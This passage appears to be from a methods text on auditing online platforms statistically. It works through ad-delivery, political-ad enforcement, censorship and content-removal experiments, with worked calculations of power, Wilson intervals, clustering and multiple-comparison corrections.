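A test limited to one ad might have found more in the July repeat. The researchers already knew which ad to look for, and it reached 15 men and no women. If the setting had no effect, the chance that all 15 would be men is at most 1 in 2¹⁵, or about 1 in 33,000. This calculation deserves less weight because it was chosen after the July data were seen. Still, it suggests that the ad had become rare but the platform still treated men and women differently.

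Other AdFisher results held up better. In May, ads for a rehabilitation centre made up 16% of the ads shown to agents that had visited websites about substance abuse, while the control group saw none. The difference was significant in May and in all three July variations. Google's settings page listed no interests for the agents that saw the ads. Those agents had visited the centre's own website, so the researchers suspected remarketing, which is advertising to people who have already visited a site.

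### Who was responsible

Datta and colleagues had only black-box access to the advertising system, so they declined to say whether Google, the advertiser or an interaction between them had caused the gender difference. They also did not claim that anyone had broken a law or a Google policy, or that ordinary users would see the same difference.

Datta, Datta and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination in Online Advertising*, considered possible causes of the gap. The coaching firm, the Barrett Group, denied targeting by gender and said it had sought people over 45 with high pay and executive experience. More men than women fit that description, but the simulated men and women had behaved identically, so nothing in their browsing could have made the men look richer or more senior. The firm's criteria could explain the gap only if Google had learned from real users that men fit them more often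 and applied that pattern to the simulated users.

Google raised another possibility, that rival advertisers had outbid the Barrett Group to reach women. Google's system might also have learned that men were more likely to click on the ad. Each explanation would produce the same counts, so running more agents of the same kind would not have shown which was correct, but records held by Google and the advertiser might.

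### Paired and unpaired designs

The smallest useful block is a pair. The letting agency study sent one letter to each flat, so it was unpaired. In a paired design, the team would send both letters to each of 200 flats. Suppose both writers receive an invitation at 80 flats, only the younger one at 40, only the older one at 10, and neither at 70. The younger writer again has 120 invitations and the older one 90, but the margin of error falls from about 10 percentage points either way to about 7. It falls because both writers apply for the same flats, so flats that are hard to get or already let no longer add random differences between them.

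Two letters sent about the same flat can interfere with each other. If the clerk has one viewing slot left and gives it to the younger writer, the older one loses a slot that would otherwise have been free. The gap then looks larger than it would if the two had written about different flats. Two similar letters may also reveal the test to the clerk. Sending one letter per flat avoids both problems but requires more flats.

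Morosini and colleagues compared X's algorithmic feed with its chronological one by having every account browse both. This paired design removed differences between accounts from the comparison. However, a like on one feed may change what X shows on the other. The researchers think this would make the feeds more alike and their estimates too small. In audits of ad delivery, the pair may be two ads that run at the same time, as in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021).

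### Many observations from few accounts

An audit of a feed can collect hundreds of thousands of posts from a few hundred accounts. Posts shown to the same account resemble each other, so another post from that account adds less information than a post from a new account.

Suppose 100 accounts display a younger age and 100 an older one, and each account records 500 posts, about a fifth of which are gambling ads. If all 100,000 posts were independent, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 0.25 percentage points, and a gap of one point would look like overwhelming evidence of an age effect. If posts on the same account instead have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of posts per account. Even with ρ = 0.02, this factor is 1 + 499 × 0.02, or about 11. The standard error rises to about 0.84 points, and chance alone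 would produce a gap of one point or more about a quarter of the time.

Standard errors clustered by account make this correction even if the team doesn't know ρ. Morosini and colleagues clustered by account when they estimated the effects of age, gender and location. To compare feeds, they instead resampled whole personas, because accounts with the same persona behave alike. They had only 14 personas, and margins of error from so few clusters tend to be too narrow.

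Clustering standard errors by account allows for correlation among posts on the same account but still assumes that different accounts are independent. That assumption fails if accounts compete for the same ads. A permutation test that reshuffles treatment assignments across whole accounts does not need the assumption, but it tests only the hypothesis that the treatment has no effect on any account.

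### Correcting for many comparisons

A team that runs 20 independent tests where no real effect exists has a 64% chance of getting at least one p-value below the 5% threshold. Trying several tests on the same data and reporting the best result also makes false positives more likely.

For the five gender experiments, Datta and colleagues used the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first product above 0.05. The May p-value became 0.0000053 × 5 = 0.0000265 and remained significant. The next was 0.12 × 4 = 0.48, so the procedure stopped with only the May result significant.

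This correction limits the chance of even one false positive, which is strict when a study makes hundreds of comparisons. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false positives among the findings, much as Kline and his co-authors did with their 108 companies. It sorts the p-values and compares the k-th smallest of m with 0.05 × k/m.

Morosini and colleagues tested the effects of three signals on six kinds of content, making 18 comparisons in all. Two p-values, 0.024 and 0.031, were below 0.05. The correction for multiple comparisons required the smaller to be below 0.003 or the larger to be below 0.006, so neither result was statistically significant after the correction.

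The researchers tested the 14 personas separately, which gave 252 comparisons, and 26 of these had p-values below 0.05. Chance would produce about 13. The excess suggests that X responds to some of the signals for some personas, but nobody can tell which of the 26 are real. The comparisons also overlap because each persona's three signals share one baseline group, so false positives tend to occur in clusters. The researchers therefore relied on joint tests of all the persona effects for each kind of content. These were significant for all six kinds, but the researchers still call this part of their analysis exploratory.

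### Carry-over

One test can also affect the next on the same account. Hannák and colleagues searched Google from Boston for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain. The second search returned shops in Hawaii as well as Boston.

To find out how long this lasted, the researchers ran pairs of searches with different waits in between and compared the results of the second search with those from a browser that had made only that search. When the searches were less than ten minutes apart, the two browsers shared about seven of ten results. After ten minutes the effect disappeared. The researchers therefore waited 11 minutes after every search, so 120 searches took 22 hours. They found no carry-over on Bing.

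Waiting between tests helps only if the effects of earlier activity fade. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that watching a video was the strongest influence on later recommendations, and that the influence grew when an account watched for longer or more than once. An account that has watched cooking videos for a week is therefore a poor starting point for a test of political videos. The team can open new accounts for each test, just as AdFisher used new browsers, or randomize the order of the tests so that carry-over doesn't consistently favour one treatment.

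New accounts also have a drawback, because some effects take time to build up. Tschantz and colleagues had one browser visit websites popular with women and another visit websites popular with men. Google took about 30 hours to infer a gender for either browser, so a test that ended after an afternoon would have found no effect.

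## A complete example: testing how Facebook and Google enforced political ad rules

In the autumn of 2018, Matias and colleagues tested how Facebook and Google enforced new rules on political advertising before the US midterm elections. They published their code, data and training materials, and the study is small enough to check by hand.

### The rules

During the 2016 presidential election, Russian buyers placed ads about guns, race and immigration on Facebook and paid for them in rubles. Facebook responded in May 2018 by requiring anyone who ran a political ad in the United States to verify their identity and location and to disclose who paid for it, as Leathern (2018) announced in *Shining a Light on Ads With Political Content*.

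Two Facebook executives, Harbath and Satterfield (2018), explained in *Hard Questions* what counted as political. The rule covered ads for a candidate or ballot measure, and ads that took a position on any of 20 issues to influence public debate or an election. An immigration lawyer could advertise without authorization unless the ad also called for immigration reform. The federal election regulator had not regulated such "issue ads" in 2018 because they are hard to define. Harbath and Satterfield expected Facebook to miss some political ads and to flag some nonpolitical ads by mistake.

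Google's rule was much narrower. Google (2018) required verification only for ads that featured a federal candidate or an elected federal officeholder. Ads about issues or for candidates for state governor needed no verification.

Facebook soon drew complaints, including for blocking an ad for Bush's Beans, a food brand that shares its name with two presidents. The audit team's Nextgov article, *We Tested Facebook’s Ad Screeners and Some Were Too Strict* (2018), describes a Florida charity that advertised its annual bicycle ride for disabled veterans. Facebook approved the ad, removed it hours later as political, refused the organiser's appeal and charged her for the ad. The team wanted to know how often the platforms made such mistakes, with which kinds of ads, and whether the mistakes favoured one party.

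Facebook's and Google's public archives could not answer this, because they left out ads that the companies had not labelled as political. None of the audit team's own ads appeared in an archive, including those that Facebook wrongly blocked. The problem has outlasted the 2018 rules. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap Hungary 2026* (2026) found that outsiders could not reconstruct how Meta had enforced its policies from its public Ad Library alone. Archives of this kind can still help answer other questions. Edelson, Sakhuja and colleagues (2019) used them in *An Analysis of United States Online Political Advertising Transparency* to study how advertisers had spread 1.3 million political ads.

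### Ads that only look political

The team needed ads that the rules allowed but that a hasty reviewer or a crude filter might mistake for political ones. They designed three kinds with advice from election lawyers.

For the album ads, their software collected candidates' names and searched a retailer's catalogue for music by artists with the same surnames. It then filled in a template inviting people to check out an album "from the one and only", followed by just the artist's surname. The team aimed each ad at the state or district where the candidate was running. If a Ms Parton were running for Congress, for example, voters in her district might see an ad for a Dolly Parton CD.

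The park ads urged people to visit a particular national park "before it's destroyed by climate change". The parade ads promoted real Veterans Day parades, which take place just after the election, and asked people to respect the military. The team classified the park ads as left-leaning, the parade ads as right-leaning, and each album ad according to the candidate's party.

The design had four variables with two values each: ad type (album or issue, with park and parade ads counted as issue ads), leaning, location (a state or federal election) and poster (an advertiser who appeared to be in the United States or abroad). That would make 16 cells, but the team put all issue ads in the state category, which left 12. With about 20 ads per cell, each platform would receive about 240.

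Seven US citizens served as testers, and six of them posted the Facebook ads. They offered one dollar or pound a day for each ad over 48 hours and recorded whether the platform published it or blocked it under its election rules. Facebook rejected one album ad because the cover showed too much skin, so the team replaced the picture and did not count the rejection.

### How many ads to post

A study's power is the chance that it will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. More ads give more power but cost more money and take more of the testers' time. Matias and colleagues wanted to detect differences of at least 5 percentage points in their main comparisons. They reasoned that a very large study might find differences too small to matter.

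They simulated thousands of possible audits to choose a sample size, following a framework by the political scientist Graeme Blair and colleagues that breaks a study's design into four parts. The example below applies the framework to a simpler case.

1. The model is an imaginary version of the system. Suppose a platform publishes every right-leaning ad in the study and wrongly blocks 5% of the left-leaning ones.
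2. The inquiry is the quantity the study sets out to estimate, here the gap of 5 points.
3. The data strategy is the way the team collects its cases. It posts 120 ads of each leaning.
4. The answer strategy is the analysis. The team applies Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, with the usual 5% threshold.

A computer runs this imaginary study many times, choosing at random which left-leaning ads the platform blocks, and counts how often the test detects the gap. If the platform blocks no right-leaning ads, it must block at least six left-leaning ads for the test to detect the gap. It blocks that many in only about 56% of runs, so the study would miss a real 5-point gap nearly half the time. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which would take about 160 ads of each leaning. If the team instead compares all 240 ads on this platform with 240 on another that makes no mistakes,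 it will detect a 5-point gap about 98% of the time.

By this rough calculation, the audit had a good chance of detecting a gap between Facebook and Google, but not of detecting a partisan gap of the same size within Facebook.

Before collecting data, the team registered its analysis plan and code with the Open Science Framework, a public research archive. Registration stops researchers from trying many comparisons and presenting the most striking one as if they had planned it.

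### What the platforms blocked

The testers posted 477 ads between 17 September and 10 October 2018. Facebook blocked 10 of 238 and Google blocked none of 239.

| Ad type | Blocked by Facebook | Facebook's error rate | 95% interval | Blocked by Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albums | 1 of 157 | 0.6% | 0.1% to 3.5% | 0 of 158 |
| National parks | 7 of 40 | 17.5% | 8.7% to 32% | 0 of 40 |
| Veterans Day parades | 2 of 41 | 4.9% | 1.3% to 16% | 0 of 41 |
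| All ads | 10 of 238 | 4.2% | 2.3% to 7.6% | 0 of 239 |

Facebook blocked 11% of the park and parade ads, compared with fewer than 1% of the album ads. That difference is statistically significant (p = 0.005), although the team describes this part of the analysis as exploratory. The overall rate of 4.2% depends on the mix of ads, about two-thirds of which were for albums. With equal numbers of all three kinds and the same error rate for each, the overall rate would have been 7.7%.

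Facebook blocked seven of the 119 left-leaning ads and three of the 119 right-leaning ones. If Facebook ignored political leaning, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time, so the audit found no evidence of partisan bias. But it did not rule out bias, because the data are consistent with an error rate anywhere from about 2 percentage points lower for left-leaning ads to about 8 points higher.

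The album ads give the fairest test of partisan bias because they all used the same template. Facebook blocked none of the 79 that shared a surname with a Democrat and one of the 78 that shared a surname with a Republican. The tilt against left-leaning ads therefore comes entirely from the ads for parks and parades, where the left-leaning and right-leaning versions also differed in subject. Facebook's reviewers may have reacted to the words "climate change" rather than to the political leaning they suggest.

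### Wilson intervals and the meaning of zero

The intervals in the table show which long-run error rates are compatible with the results. A common approximation, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed error rate and n is the number of ads, fails for Google. Because p̂ = 0, the estimated standard error (the square-root term) is also zero, and the interval would run from 0% to 0%. This would wrongly imply that a sample of 239 ads can prove Google's long-run error rate is exactly zero.

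Matias and colleagues used the Wilson method, which avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate p. The interval contains every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For Facebook, p̂ is 10/238, or 4.2%. If the true rate were 7.6%, the standard error for 238 ads would be about 1.7 points, and 4.2% would lie 1.96 standard errors below the true rate. With any higher true rate, 4.2% would be more than 1.96 standard errors away. If the true rate were 2.3%, the standard error would be about 0.97 points, and 4.2% would lie 1.96 standard errors above the true rate. The interval therefore runs from 2.3% to 7.6%.

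For Google, p̂ is zero, so the condition simplifies to p ≤ 1.96²/(n + 1.96²). With n = 239, the limit is 3.84/242.84, or about 1.6%. Google might have wrongly blocked as many as one in 63 ads like these without the team seeing any mistakes.

Even if Google's true rate of blocking permissible ads were zero, that would not show that it enforced its rule well, because a filter that blocks nothing would also have a rate of zero. Journalists had accused Google of failing to apply its restrictions to ads by major candidates. Matias and colleagues did not test for this because placing real campaign ads carried legal and ethical risks.

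Google's narrow rule also limits what the comparison with Facebook can show. Only 79 of the 239 Google ads, all for albums, used the surname of a federal candidate. The others, for parks, parades and albums matched to candidates for governor, were well outside Google's written rule. Google made no mistakes on the 79 ads, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 4.6%. Facebook made one mistake on 78 ads of the same kind, so these results are no evidence that Google was more accurate. Most of the gap between the companies is probably because Facebook tried to regulate issue ads and Google did not.

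Researchers can study wrongly permitted ads without placing any themselves. In *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues examined 4.2 million political and 29.6 million non-political ads. Among ads that advertisers had not declared as political, Facebook often missed political ones and also mistakenly labelled others as political, according to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*. The study covered real ads, and far more of them than Matias and colleagues' study did. But the researchers had to decide afterwards which ads were political, whereas Matias and colleagues wrote theirs to be permissible.

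### Objections to the result

The error rate depends on whether the blocked ads were permissible, and the park ads are open to dispute. MediaPost's *Facebook to require identity verification for ads* reports that Facebook's list of issues included the environment. A reviewer could argue that an ad that warns of climate change destroying a park takes a position on that issue. The team could answer that the ad only asks people to visit the park and doesn't ask them to support a policy, much as the immigration lawyer's ad only offers a service. To check their reading of the rules, the team appealed two of the ten decisions. Facebook reversed both, which supports their reading, but the other eight decisions remain unchecked. Without the park ads, Facebook's error rate falls to 3 in 198, or 1.5%.

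The small number of accounts is a more serious weakness. Six people posted 238 Facebook ads, an average of about 40 each, but the Wilson intervals are calculated as if the ads were independent. Facebook might have been more likely to block an account's ads after it had already blocked one. A correlation of only 0.05 between ads from the same account would make the standard errors about 1.7 times as large.

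This matters most when comparing posters by location. Facebook blocked eight of 120 ads from posters who appeared to be in the United States and two of 118 from those who appeared to be abroad, although one might expect it to examine foreign payments more closely after politicians criticised it for accepting rubles. The difference is not statistically significant, and with so few accounts, one unlucky tester could have produced much of it.

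The testers' budgets of one unit of currency a day may also have affected the result, because a platform may review expensive ads more carefully. Closer review might catch mistakes before they affected an advertiser, or it might block more ads, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

The main finding holds despite these objections, though its exact size is uncertain. The successful appeals and separate news reports suggest that Facebook did block permissible ads for civic events. In 2019 Facebook changed its policies to accommodate government advertisers, but Matias and colleagues could not confirm that their audit had contributed to the change.

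### Inferring an unwritten rule from Chinese censorship

Chinese social media sites do not publish a full list of what they censor. *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014) used an experiment to infer what censors remove. In earlier work, King and colleagues had found signs that censors removed posts about protests and other collective action, even posts that supported the government. Many scholars had believed that censors removed criticism of the government.

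That earlier work relied on posts that had appeared online, at least briefly. But many sites use software to hold some submissions for review before publication, and outsiders never see the ones the site then deletes. In the experiment, software held 40% of submissions, and 63% of those never appeared. A study of published posts would therefore have missed about a quarter of everything the researchers submitted, much as Facebook's archive omitted wrongly blocked ads.

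King and colleagues opened two accounts on each of 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts in three rounds between April and July 2013. Assistants wrote every post by hand about events then in the news. In each round, each account submitted one post about a collective action event and one about an event on another topic. One post supported the government and the other criticised it. The researchers randomised which post was supportive, the order of the posts and the events they covered. To keep other differences small, the same assistants wrote all four kinds of post, using the same keywords and 100 to 200 characters per post.

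Writing about a collective action event raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Criticising the government instead of supporting it made almost no difference. Across 12 topics, the estimated effects of criticism fell evenly on both sides of zero, and all but one of the confidence intervals included zero.

This experiment spread its posts across 200 accounts, so one unusual account could distort the results far less than in the Facebook study, which used six. Its main weakness is that King and colleagues found only four collective action events during the study, including a funeral after a self-immolation over Tibet and a deadly clash in Xinjiang. They compared these with eight topics such as a rental tax and fines for driving through yellow lights. The researchers could randomly choose which event each account posted about, but not whether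 that event involved protest, so censors might have been reacting to something else about the four events, such as ethnic conflict. To address this, they added posts on borderline cases and found that censors left posts about Tibet and Xinjiang alone when no collective action was involved.

King and colleagues also built their own social media site in China, which gave them an inside view that Matias and colleagues never had of Facebook. The company that supplied the software advised them on how to censor and suggested hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users. The software could automatically filter posts by keyword, by the user's internet address or earlier posts, and in many other ways. The researchers concluded that most sites with automatic review use keyword filters. In the experiment, such filters held back posts that supported the government slightly more often than critical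 ones. Human censors then corrected the filters' mistakes, so the final decisions followed a much clearer rule than the filters did.

### Two ways to report an intimate image on X

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how X responds when someone asks it to remove a nude image posted without their consent. Victims can report the image under X's own policy, which forbids such images, including sexual deepfakes. If they took the picture themselves, they can instead file a copyright claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that requires platforms to act on valid claims.

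The researchers generated nude images of five women who did not exist and posted each image from ten new accounts, for a total of 50 posts. They reported the posts from five accounts as copyright violations and those from the other five as non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the accounts. It removed none of the 25 images in the nudity group within three weeks and took no action against those accounts.

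With a difference this large, the number of accounts matters much less than it did at Facebook. X removed all the copyright-reported images of each woman within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals may reflect only about five separate decisions. It is therefore more cautious to count accounts than images. Only one of the 252 ways to choose five accounts out of ten puts every account with removed images in the copyright group. If Li and colleagues had assigned the accounts at random, that result would have had a one-sided p-value of 1/252, or about 0.004. However, they describe matching the accounts closely and don't mention assigning them to a reporting route at random. They also filed the copyright reports a week after the nudity reports, so a change at X during that week could in principle explain the difference, though it would have to be drastic.

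The reason X treated the reports differently is less certain. Li and colleagues plausibly attribute the gap to the legal force behind copyright claims, but the two forms also had different requirements. The copyright form required a street address, a link to the original image and a legal statement, while the nudity form required official identification. In an early trial, X did not act on a short copyright message and asked for more information. Because the experiment compares two complete reporting procedures, it cannot separate the effect of the law from that of the paperwork.

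US law has since changed. From 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to have a system that removes such images within 48 hours of a valid report, and each violation can cost $53,088 (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*). Repeating the experiment now would show whether X has begun to act on nudity reports. If it has, Li and colleagues' explanation would be much more convincing.

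## Audits of who is shown an advertisement

After a platform approves an ad, it chooses which people in the target audience will see it. This choice is called ad delivery. An employer can ask to reach every adult in a state and find that nearly everyone who saw the job ad was a man. Researchers have audited ad delivery mostly by buying ads and studying the statistics that platforms give every advertiser.

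### From the target audience to the auction

The advertiser supplies the text, picture and link, and chooses a target audience, which might be all adults in the country or a list of people that the advertiser uploads. The advertiser also sets a budget and an objective, such as getting as many clicks as possible.

The platform does the rest. Each time it has room to show someone an ad, it holds an instant auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person, and it usually sets their bids for them. The highest bid does not always win. On Meta's platforms, which include Facebook, the winner is the ad with the highest total value. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

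total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click.

A small difference in predicted click rates can produce a large difference in who sees an ad. Suppose an advertiser offers $1 per click for a lumber job ad, and the platform predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women would click. Leaving ad quality aside, the ad is worth 3 cents when shown to a man and 2 cents when shown to a woman. If the best rival ad is worth 2.5 cents for everyone, the lumber ad wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman, even though the predicted click rate for women is two-thirds of the rate for men. Rival bids vary in real auctions, so the split is rarely this extreme.

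### Other explanations for a skewed audience

An ad can reach a mostly male audience for reasons other than the platform's predictions. Imana and colleagues list several in their 2021 audit of job ads. The advertiser may have chosen a target audience with few women, or asked the platform to maximize clicks, which indirectly favors men if they click on the ad more often. More men may have been online that day, or other advertisers may have bid more to reach women. Neither AdFisher nor Sweeney's searches for names could separate the platform's effect from that of other advertisers' bids.

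Competition between advertisers can by itself skew who sees an ad. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50 and changed nothing else. The audience was more than 55% men at very low budgets and less than 45% men at high budgets. This fits an earlier suggestion that women cost more to reach, so that advertisers with little money lose the auctions to show them ads.

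### Two ads in the same auctions

To rule out these causes, Ali and colleagues ran ads with different content at the same time, with the same target audience, budget and objective, and compared the ads with each other. If more men are online, or if rivals bid more for women, both ads are affected. The comparison works even if neither ad reaches equal numbers of men and women.

An ad for bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% men on average, while one for cosmetics reached over 90% women. The picture had a large effect on who saw the ad, and the headline and text had little. When the researchers swapped the two pictures six and a half hours into a run, the ads' audiences switched within an hour, although men and women kept clicking at about the same rates as before.

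This suggested that Facebook was classifying the pictures before users had reacted to them. To check, the researchers made ten pictures 98% transparent. Users saw a blank white square, but the file still contained the picture. When the researchers targeted all US adults, the ads with stereotypically masculine pictures reached audiences that were about 60% men, and those with stereotypically feminine pictures reached audiences that were about 45% men, whether or not the picture was visible. Users could not have reacted to a picture they couldn't see, so image-classification software is by far the most likely cause of the difference.

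The researchers then advertised 11 kinds of jobs, each with five different pictures. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% men and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% women for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. Audiences for different kinds of housing ranged from 51% to 72% Black.

Facebook reports the gender of an ad's audience but not its race. North Carolina's public voter records do list race, so the researchers uploaded lists of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They could then tell the race of the people who saw an ad from Facebook's report of where they saw it. For the housing ads, the researchers repeated each test with the regions reversed, in case people in one region were more interested in a certain kind of home.

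### Jobs with the same requirements

Facebook could argue that it shows lumber jobs to men because more men have the relevant experience. This might be a legal defence, since US law allows employers to advertise according to genuine job qualifications. In 2021, Imana and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by pairing jobs that have similar requirements but employ different proportions of men and women.

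One pair of ads was for delivery jobs at Domino's, a pizza chain, and Instacart, a grocery service. According to figures the researchers cite, 98% of Domino's drivers are men and more than 50% of Instacart's are women. The Domino's figure comes from a pay report on British stores, while the ads ran in North Carolina, but this matters little because the researchers used the figures only to predict which ad's audience would have the larger share of men. The other pairs were for software engineering jobs at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales jobs at a car dealership and a jeweller. All the ads linked to real vacancies and used neutral pictures, such as a company logo.

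LinkedIn reports the counties of an ad's audience but not their gender, so the researchers divided North Carolina's counties into two halves and uploaded a list with only male voters from the first half and only female voters from the second. If LinkedIn reported a viewer in the first half, that person was presumably a man. The researchers reversed the halves in other lists so that a difference between the places would not look like a gender difference in every run.

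The skew is the difference between the share of women in one ad's audience and the share in the other's. If s₁ and s₂ are these shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of showings, and ŝ is the share of women for both ads combined, the test statistic is

z = (s₂ − s₁) / √(ŝ(1 − ŝ)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

The denominator is the standard error, so z is the difference between the two ads in standard errors. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The following counts are from one of the LinkedIn runs and cover showings in the counties that LinkedIn reported.

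| Ad | Men | Women | Total | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino's | 241 | 233 | 474 | 49.2% |
| Instacart | 194 | 232 | 426 | 54.5% |
| Both | 435 | 465 | 900 | 51.7% |

The skew is 5.3 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.517 × 0.483 × (1/474 + 1/426)), or about 3.3 points. z is therefore about 1.59, so the difference is not statistically significant.

The researchers ran each of the three pairs on three lists, for nine tests per platform. Facebook's delivery was significantly skewed in all nine. For example, Facebook showed the Domino's ad to relatively more men than the Instacart ad, and the Netflix ad to relatively more women than the Nvidia ad. On LinkedIn only one test was significant, just past the threshold, and the researchers report that its skew was in the opposite direction to what they expected. If there were no real skew, there would still be a 37% chance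 of at least one significant result in nine tests.

The evidence that LinkedIn delivers ads fairly is weaker than the evidence that Facebook skews them. The 95% confidence interval for LinkedIn's 5.3-point difference runs from about −1 to 12 points, so the test could have missed a sizeable skew. LinkedIn also hides data from counties where an ad reached only one or two people, which removed over 40% of the showings in this run.

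The researchers had asked both platforms to find people likely to respond to the ad, so Facebook might have attributed the gaps to the advertiser's objective. They repeated the Facebook tests with the objective of reaching as many people as possible. The gaps shrank but were still statistically significant in at least two of the three tests for each pair.

### What the design holds equal

| Factor | How the paired-ad design handles it |
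|---|---|
| Target list, budget, objective and running time | The same for both ads |
| Who is online and what rivals bid | Beyond the researchers' control, but the same for both ads |
| Qualifications | Similar for both jobs, if the researchers have chosen well |
| Employer's name, logo and web page | Different, since this is what the experiment varies |
| Gender or race | A trait of real people, which nobody can assign |
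| County or region | Tied to gender or race within each list, then reversed in other lists |
| Who sees which ad | The platform's choice, and the outcome of the experiment |

Researchers can draw the people on each list at random, but they do not randomly assign who sees the Domino's ad and who sees the Instacart ad. The study is a controlled experiment, and its conclusions depend on the two ads running under the same conditions. If they do, a difference between their audiences shows that the platform treated the ads differently because of what they contained or linked to.

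The comparison of the Instacart and Domino's ads does not show that the platform's predictions were wrong. Women may be more interested in driving for Instacart, perhaps because of the hours or because they already know other women who do it. The design makes a difference in qualifications an unlikely explanation, but a difference in interest remains possible. A platform could predict women's interest correctly and still turn a modest difference in interest into a much larger difference in who hears about the job, as in the lumber example.

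The two ads also compete for the same people, so each might reach a more balanced audience if it ran alone. Ali and colleagues found similar skews when they gave their ads separate audiences, which suggests that this competition has little effect.

The z-test also has a weakness, because it treats every showing as independent. In the 2021 audit, someone who saw an ad three times counted three times. This could matter for a borderline result like LinkedIn's, but Facebook's z-scores for the sales jobs were 11 or more. Repeat viewing would bring them below 1.96 only if it made the variance more than 30 times larger than the test assumes.

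### Colleges and race

*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) applied the same idea to ads for colleges. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. For-profit colleges have faced accusations of targeting racial minorities, and their graduates often do poorly in the job market. If Meta's system had learned from past behaviour, it might show these colleges' ads disproportionately to Black users, even when a college asked for a balanced audience.

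The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones. All six offered online degrees, and most accepted the large majority of applicants. The ads had the same wording apart from the college's name, and each showed a picture of the campus or a logo. Each ad targeted a list of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters from different regions of North Carolina, and the researchers repeated each test with the regions reversed. This time they counted the people who saw each ad instead of the number of times it was shown, so repeat viewing could not inflate the sample.

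In all six tests, the for-profit college's ad reached an audience with a larger share of Black users than the public college's ad did. Five of the differences were statistically significant. The researchers used a one-sided test, which requires z to exceed only 1.64, but correcting for six comparisons did not change the conclusion.

The researchers next used pictures from the colleges' own advertising, which more often showed Black students for the for-profit colleges and white students for the public ones. When the ads used pictures typical of each type of college, the racial skew in who was shown the ads grew. For Strayer University and Colorado State University, it was 7 percentage points in one test with neutral ads and 11 in one with realistic ads. The 11-point figure reflects what happens in practice, but it doesn't separate the effect of the college from that of the face in the picture.

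The researchers also tested three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment, pairing each with another college. An ad for one of them, DeVry University, reached an audience that was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State. Two of the three pairs showed a significant skew. The colleges in a pair differ in more than racial make-up, since one may be better known or have more graduates among the users' relatives. The researchers reduced such differences by choosing non-elite colleges and a large audience in another state, but could not remove them.

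### When race is a guess

Few US states list race in their voter records. In the other states, auditors have to infer it, often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that someone belongs to each racial group from the racial make-up of their neighbourhood and of people who share their surname. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) tested BISG on 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race they knew, assigning a race whenever the probability was above 50%. About 47% of the people it classified as Black were white, and another 3% belonged to other groups. Among those it classified as white, 14% were Black.

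Ignoring these errors makes a skew look smaller. Suppose an auditor uploads a list of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters, and the platform shows a neutral ad to 6.5% of each group, or 975 people. A job ad reaches 13% fewer Black users (848) and 13% more white users (1,102). Black users make up 50% of the neutral ad's audience and 43.5% of the job ad's, a skew of 6.5 points. With nearly 2,000 people per ad, the z-statistic for this difference is about 4.

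If the auditor has inferred race with BISG, only half of the people on the "Black" list are Black. The platform under-serves that half and over-serves the other, and the two effects cancel out. The "white" list also includes some Black people. At North Carolina's error rates, the auditor would measure a skew of only 2.2 points. The z-score would fall to about 1.4, and the auditor would report no significant skew.

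Imana and colleagues prove that the error always works in this direction in their model. If there is no skew, the mistakes affect both ads equally and the auditor correctly finds none. The proof assumes that the platform responds to people's true race, or to behaviour that closely follows it, which may not always hold. BISG tends to misclassify white people who live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, and a platform that also uses location might treat them much as it treats their Black neighbours. The measured skew would then be closer to the true skew.

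The researchers propose a correction in which an auditor first measures the error rates on voters whose race is known, then uses those rates and the platform's totals to estimate how many people of each race saw each ad. In simulations, this recovered skews that the ordinary test had missed. The correction makes the same assumption about how the platform behaves, and it treats the error rates as exactly known, so the corrected result looks more certain than it should.

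### Meta's settlement

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its delivery of housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. The two sides settled at once. According to the department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act. It also gave up a tool that found audiences similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

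Meta switched the system on for US housing ads in January 2023. The system repeatedly checks who has seen an ad so far, then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the audience closer to a baseline. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), Meta's own account, reports that the company extended the system to US employment and credit ads in October 2023, which the settlement did not require, and planned to bring it to Canada the same month.

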